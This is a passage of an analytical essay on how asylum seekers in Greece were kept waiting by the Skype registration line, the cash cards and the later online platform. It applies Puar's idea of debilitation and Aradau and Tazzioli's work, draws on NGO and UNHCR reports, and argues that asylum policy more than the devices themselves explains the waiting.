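The term "debilitation" comes from *The Right to Maim* (2017) by Jasbir Puar, a theorist of gender and disability. Puar revises Michel Foucault's idea of biopolitics, the government of people as a living population with birth rates, illnesses and lifespans. Foucault held that modern states make some people live and let others die. Puar argues that a state can also keep a population alive in poor condition. The book's main example is Israel's treatment of Palestinians, in which soldiers shoot to wound and the wounded depend on damaged hospitals. Debilitation also covers slower harm, such as dangerous work or years without proper health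 care. Puar distinguishes it from disability, which a state may recognise with benefits and legal protection, because many worn-down people never get that recognition.

Aradau applies the concept to people waiting for an appointment. She writes that experimentality works by "rearranging rather than redressing precarity", meaning the insecurity of people without stable papers, income or housing. This is a probable reconstruction of how that wears them down. A new device changes what people must do to get papers, and they spend weeks finding out how it works. Meanwhile they cannot work legally or rely on a public hospital. Then the procedure changes and what they have learnt is useless. They end up poorer and more tired, although nobody has injured them.

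This is very different from gunshot wounds, and a critic could fairly say that the word "debilitation" likens a bad booking system to an army. Only the slower kind of harm in Puar's account applies to Greece, and researchers would need evidence about people's health and circumstances over time to show it.

### Subtraction in Calais

Aradau and Tazzioli also had doubts about the word. Half of their article covers Calais after the French authorities cleared the camp known as the "jungle" in October 2016. Police stopped migrants from settling again by ruining their tents and sleeping bags. The authorities let charities hand out food at a single industrial site, for two hours in the evening and later for two hours at midday as well. Despite a court judgment, the city refused to install showers until September 2017, arguing that they would encourage people to stay.

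Aradau and Tazzioli accept that this debilitates people, but they prefer to call the authorities' method "subtraction". They take the term from the architectural theorist Keller Easterling, who wrote about the removal of buildings, and use it to mean taking away what migrants need, such as a place to sleep or a legal route.

The article applies subtraction to France and treats the Greek cash cards as extraction, but subtraction also describes the Skype line rather well. Aradau and Tazzioli write that subtraction can leave asylum law in place while removing access to it. The Skype line came close to this, because most people could try to exercise their right for only an hour or two a week. Subtraction is also easier to test than debilitation, since a timetable can show that a route has narrowed but not that somebody's health has got worse.

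### Forced techno-users

In *The technological obstructions of asylum*, Tazzioli (2021) argues that obstruction matters more than surveillance. The article draws on fieldwork in Athens and on Lesvos between 2017 and 2020, and calls asylum seekers "forced hindered techno-users". They must use apps to reach the people who decide about their papers and money, and the apps hinder them. An Iranian man in Athens had gone three months without his cash payment. He rang a landline that nobody answered, then tried WhatsApp, which stopped working for this purpose. He had to use a Viber number instead, and it took him days to discover that it accepted only written messages.

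Tazzioli uses Puar's term "debilitated" for people in this position, and adds that they can be debilitated without being destitute. According to the article, their confusion is also a way of governing them, not just a side effect. The evidence for this is mixed. The agencies deliberately sent the date of an appointment in one text and the time and place in another, only the day before. An interviewee said that this was to prevent disorder. But another interviewee said that the landline went unanswered because staff were too busy, which sounds like an ordinary overstretched help desk.

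The cash cards are a better example of deliberate obstruction. In May 2020, during the pandemic, cash machines appeared outside the camps on Lesvos and Samos, and from then on asylum seekers' cards worked only at those machines and at set times. PFS, the card company, told Tazzioli that being able to switch cards on and off was a "good and fair way of controlling refugees". This restriction did depend on the device, because banknotes can't be switched off.

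Elsewhere Tazzioli criticizes the "techno-hype" in research on border technology, an excitement about new systems that hides migrants' own struggles. This criticism is also a useful caution about the idea of debilitation, because a study that shows people only as exhausted users of an app can make it seem that they never fought back.

### The 2018 protest over cash cards

Asylum seekers in Athens did fight back. In late July 2018 demonstrators began blocking the centre on Akominatou Street where Catholic Relief Services, UNHCR's partner, registered people for cash cards. On 6 August some of them broke in and occupied it. They wanted faster payments for themselves and everyone else who was waiting. UNHCR (2018) condemned the threats and violence but acknowledged the complaints, and explained that eligibility checks could cause delays. Almost 52,000 people received cash that July. The centre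 normally saw about 100 people a day, and UNHCR's *Cash assistance to hundreds of refugees disrupted by ongoing blockade* (2018) describes how the protest disrupted assistance for others who relied on the centre.

In the autumn Catholic Relief Services moved to temporary premises and enrolled 2,607 people in six weeks, a backlog large enough to suggest that the delays the protesters complained of were real. UNHCR (2018) reported in November that new applications would follow a "simpler and quicker procedure", but it still called the protesters' grievance "perceived delays".

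The episode counts against blaming the card. The protesters were demanding it, and the queue shrank when the agencies put more effort into enrolment, without changing the card. The protest also shows that months of waiting had not left these people too worn down to organise.

### Access while the Skype line was open

Getting into the Greek asylum system was hard long before applicants used Skype to do it. The Greek Council for Refugees calls access a "structural and endemic problem" that goes back to the years when the police handled claims, and cites a 2005 report by the Greek Ombudsman on the Athens police. When the Asylum Service took over in 2013, people queued at its Attica office instead.

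The largest study of the Skype years is *Lives on hold* (2021) by Mobile Info Team, an aid group that advises asylum seekers in Greece. The group reviewed 1,132 of its case files and interviewed 25 people between May and August 2021. It found an average wait of 14 months. Most interviewees had heard about the Skype line from other asylum seekers, and hardly any from officials.

The figure of 14 months is a maximum. Mobile Info Team wrote in its *Input by civil society to the 2022 Asylum Report* (2022), prepared for the EU's asylum agency, that people spent "up to 14 months" trying to get through. UNHCR estimated that it took one to two months of calling in 2019, and one man told Tazzioli that he got through in three weeks. The pandemic may explain part of the difference.

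The way the group finds its cases probably explains more. Someone who gets through in three weeks has little reason to write to an aid group, so its files contain too many of the worst cases. They may also miss people who gave up early or never had a phone. The files are good evidence of how the system fails and what happens to people when it does, but not of how often it fails, and any average taken from them covers only people who asked for help. A good many people did get in. In 2021 the Asylum Service registered 22,040 people on the mainland, Crete and Rhodes, though some of them came through other routes.

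### After the line closed

On 22 November 2021 the government closed the Skype line to first-time applicants. It stayed open to repeat applicants until the following summer, when the Greek Ministry of Migration and Asylum (2022) announced that an online platform would replace it. First-time applicants on the mainland were now supposed to register at reception centres, but the government had not yet opened the two new ones it had promised. The only existing centre, at Fylakio near the Turkish border, had room for 282 people and did not admit anyone who simply turned up.

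*Voices of people excluded from the asylum procedure on mainland Greece* (Linnecar and Louis, 2022), written for Mobile Info Team, describes the following months using 18 interviews and 144 case files covering 185 people. Apart from Fylakio, there were two ways into the asylum procedure. One was a "police note", an order to leave the country that police issue after detaining someone. To get one, applicants had to approach the officers they most feared, because Greek forces were illegally driving people back across the river into Turkey. Of 69 people who asked Mobile Info Team about police notes, 67 percent had not been given one. Sultan, a 23-year-old from Pakistan, got a note by going to a police station and being arrested. He then tried for weeks to register with it on Crete, where he worked on a farm and slept in a room with twenty other people and the animals. The note expired before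 the asylum office replied.

The other way to register was to prove a vulnerability such as serious illness, pregnancy or a history of torture. The proof had to come from a public or state-approved doctor, but people without papers could not use public health care. Linnecar and Louis found heavily pregnant women, amputees and people with tuberculosis who could not register. Puar's distinction between debility and disability fits Greece best here, because these people were plainly unwell and the state did not recognise them as such.

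Four in five of the 18 interviewees had been homeless or had relied on others for shelter, and three in five had health problems for which they had received no support. Nobody had examined their health when they arrived, and many had had terrible journeys, so the figures don't show how much of the harm came from waiting. The individual accounts are better evidence on this point. Carolyn, who reached Athens in October 2021, said of the Skype line that "every Wednesday and Friday you have hope", followed each time by disappointment. After the line closed she no longer had that hope, and she still depended on a friend for a place to sleep.

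### The online platform

The ministry opened its booking platform in July 2022, and the two new centres, at Malakasa near Athens and Diavata near Thessaloniki, began taking people who had booked. Applicants fill in a form, available in twelve languages, and receive a date by email. The languages include Turkish, which the Skype line had lacked. Registration takes 1 to 25 days, according to gov.gr, the Greek government's website, and applicants must stay in the centre throughout. The Greek Council for Refugees calls this de facto detention.

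Applicants no longer have to redial, and the wait seems to have become shorter for many. In a submission to the Council of Europe, I Have Rights and Mobile Info Team cite a survey of 124 people who had requested an appointment at Malakasa by May 2023. Eleven percent, about 14 people, had waited more than five months. That looks far better than an average of 14 months, but the survey covered only people who had managed to make a request. Of the 19 applicants Mobile Info Team and Refugee Legal Support interviewed in 2023, 69 percent described a platform that kept crashing or had no appointments left.

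In May 2024, the organisation that supplied the interpreters stopped work because its contract had run out and the ministry was months behind on payments. Almost every asylum office in the country stopped registering claims. The interpreters later returned, but delays continued through 2025, and the platform repeatedly showed that no appointments were available.

Greece still registered 61,629 asylum applications in 2025. *Asylum Statistics* (2025), by RSA, a legal-aid group in the Aegean, shows that reception centres took about nine in ten first applications in the first half of that year. But from 14 July to 14 October, a new law barred anyone arriving by boat from North Africa from applying. RSA's *Suspension of Asylum in Greece* reports that the authorities detained these arrivals automatically, though they later registered some of them. In August the European Court of Human Rights told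 Greece not to remove a group of Sudanese applicants until an Athens court had ruled on their request to suspend removal.

How long applicants now wait overall is unknown. The Greek Council for Refugees reports in *Regular procedure* that it asked the ministry how long first decisions were taking in 2025 and got no figures. The Asylum Service publishes nothing about bookings on the platform either.

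### The device or the policy

Access got worse after the Skype line closed, which suggests that Skype was not the main cause of the trouble. Even Mobile Info Team, which had spent years documenting the blocked lines, wrote afterwards that the system had benefits for people living far from an asylum office. The interpreters' stoppage and the 2025 suspension also cut off access without any new device. In *Blocked from the System*, the press release for the 2022 report, Mobile Info Team argues that Greece could run a safe system if it wanted to, because it had protected 19,000 Ukrainians. On this reading, the number of people who get in depends on asylum policy, and the device affects only how they wait.

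Aradau could accept nearly all of this. She claims only that each device rearranges people's insecurity, not that they would be better off with no device. That fairly describes the move from a pavement to a phone, then to a police station, and then to an online form and up to 25 days in a closed centre. The police circular that ended the Skype line was not a digital device, but in her abstract Aradau writes of "mundane (digital) devices", and because "digital" is in brackets, the phrase can include the circular.

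If a police note and an app have the same effect, the fact that the app is digital explains very little. Some harms do come from a device's design. The cash cards worked only at certain hours, and the asylum seeker's card that the ministry introduced in October 2020 no longer showed an expiry date. Mobile Info Team reported that some people missed their renewal as a result and the authorities closed their cases. But these harms are small compared with those caused by the shortage of appointments, and policy seems the better explanation for most of the waiting.

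The claim that the platform "rearranged" insecurity could also fit any outcome, since almost every reform makes something worse for somebody. Testing it requires choosing a measure in advance, and the obvious one is the time between a person's first attempt to apply and the day they receive an asylum seeker's card. If the platform's records showed that this time fell after 2022 and stayed low, without more people giving up or spending longer in confinement, the platform would have relieved insecurity and Aradau would be wrong about it.

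The case for the role Aradau gives to devices would be weaker if two groups faced the same shortage of appointments, only one had to use Skype, and both waited equally long and ended up in equally poor health. The closest comparison is the pilot around Thessaloniki, where camp residents could apply through reception staff. They waited three to six months or longer. UNHCR's 2019 estimate for people who had to call is four to six months in total, including the time spent trying to get through and the wait for registration afterwards. The waits were similar, but the camp residents didn't have to keep redialling and had somewhere to sleep.
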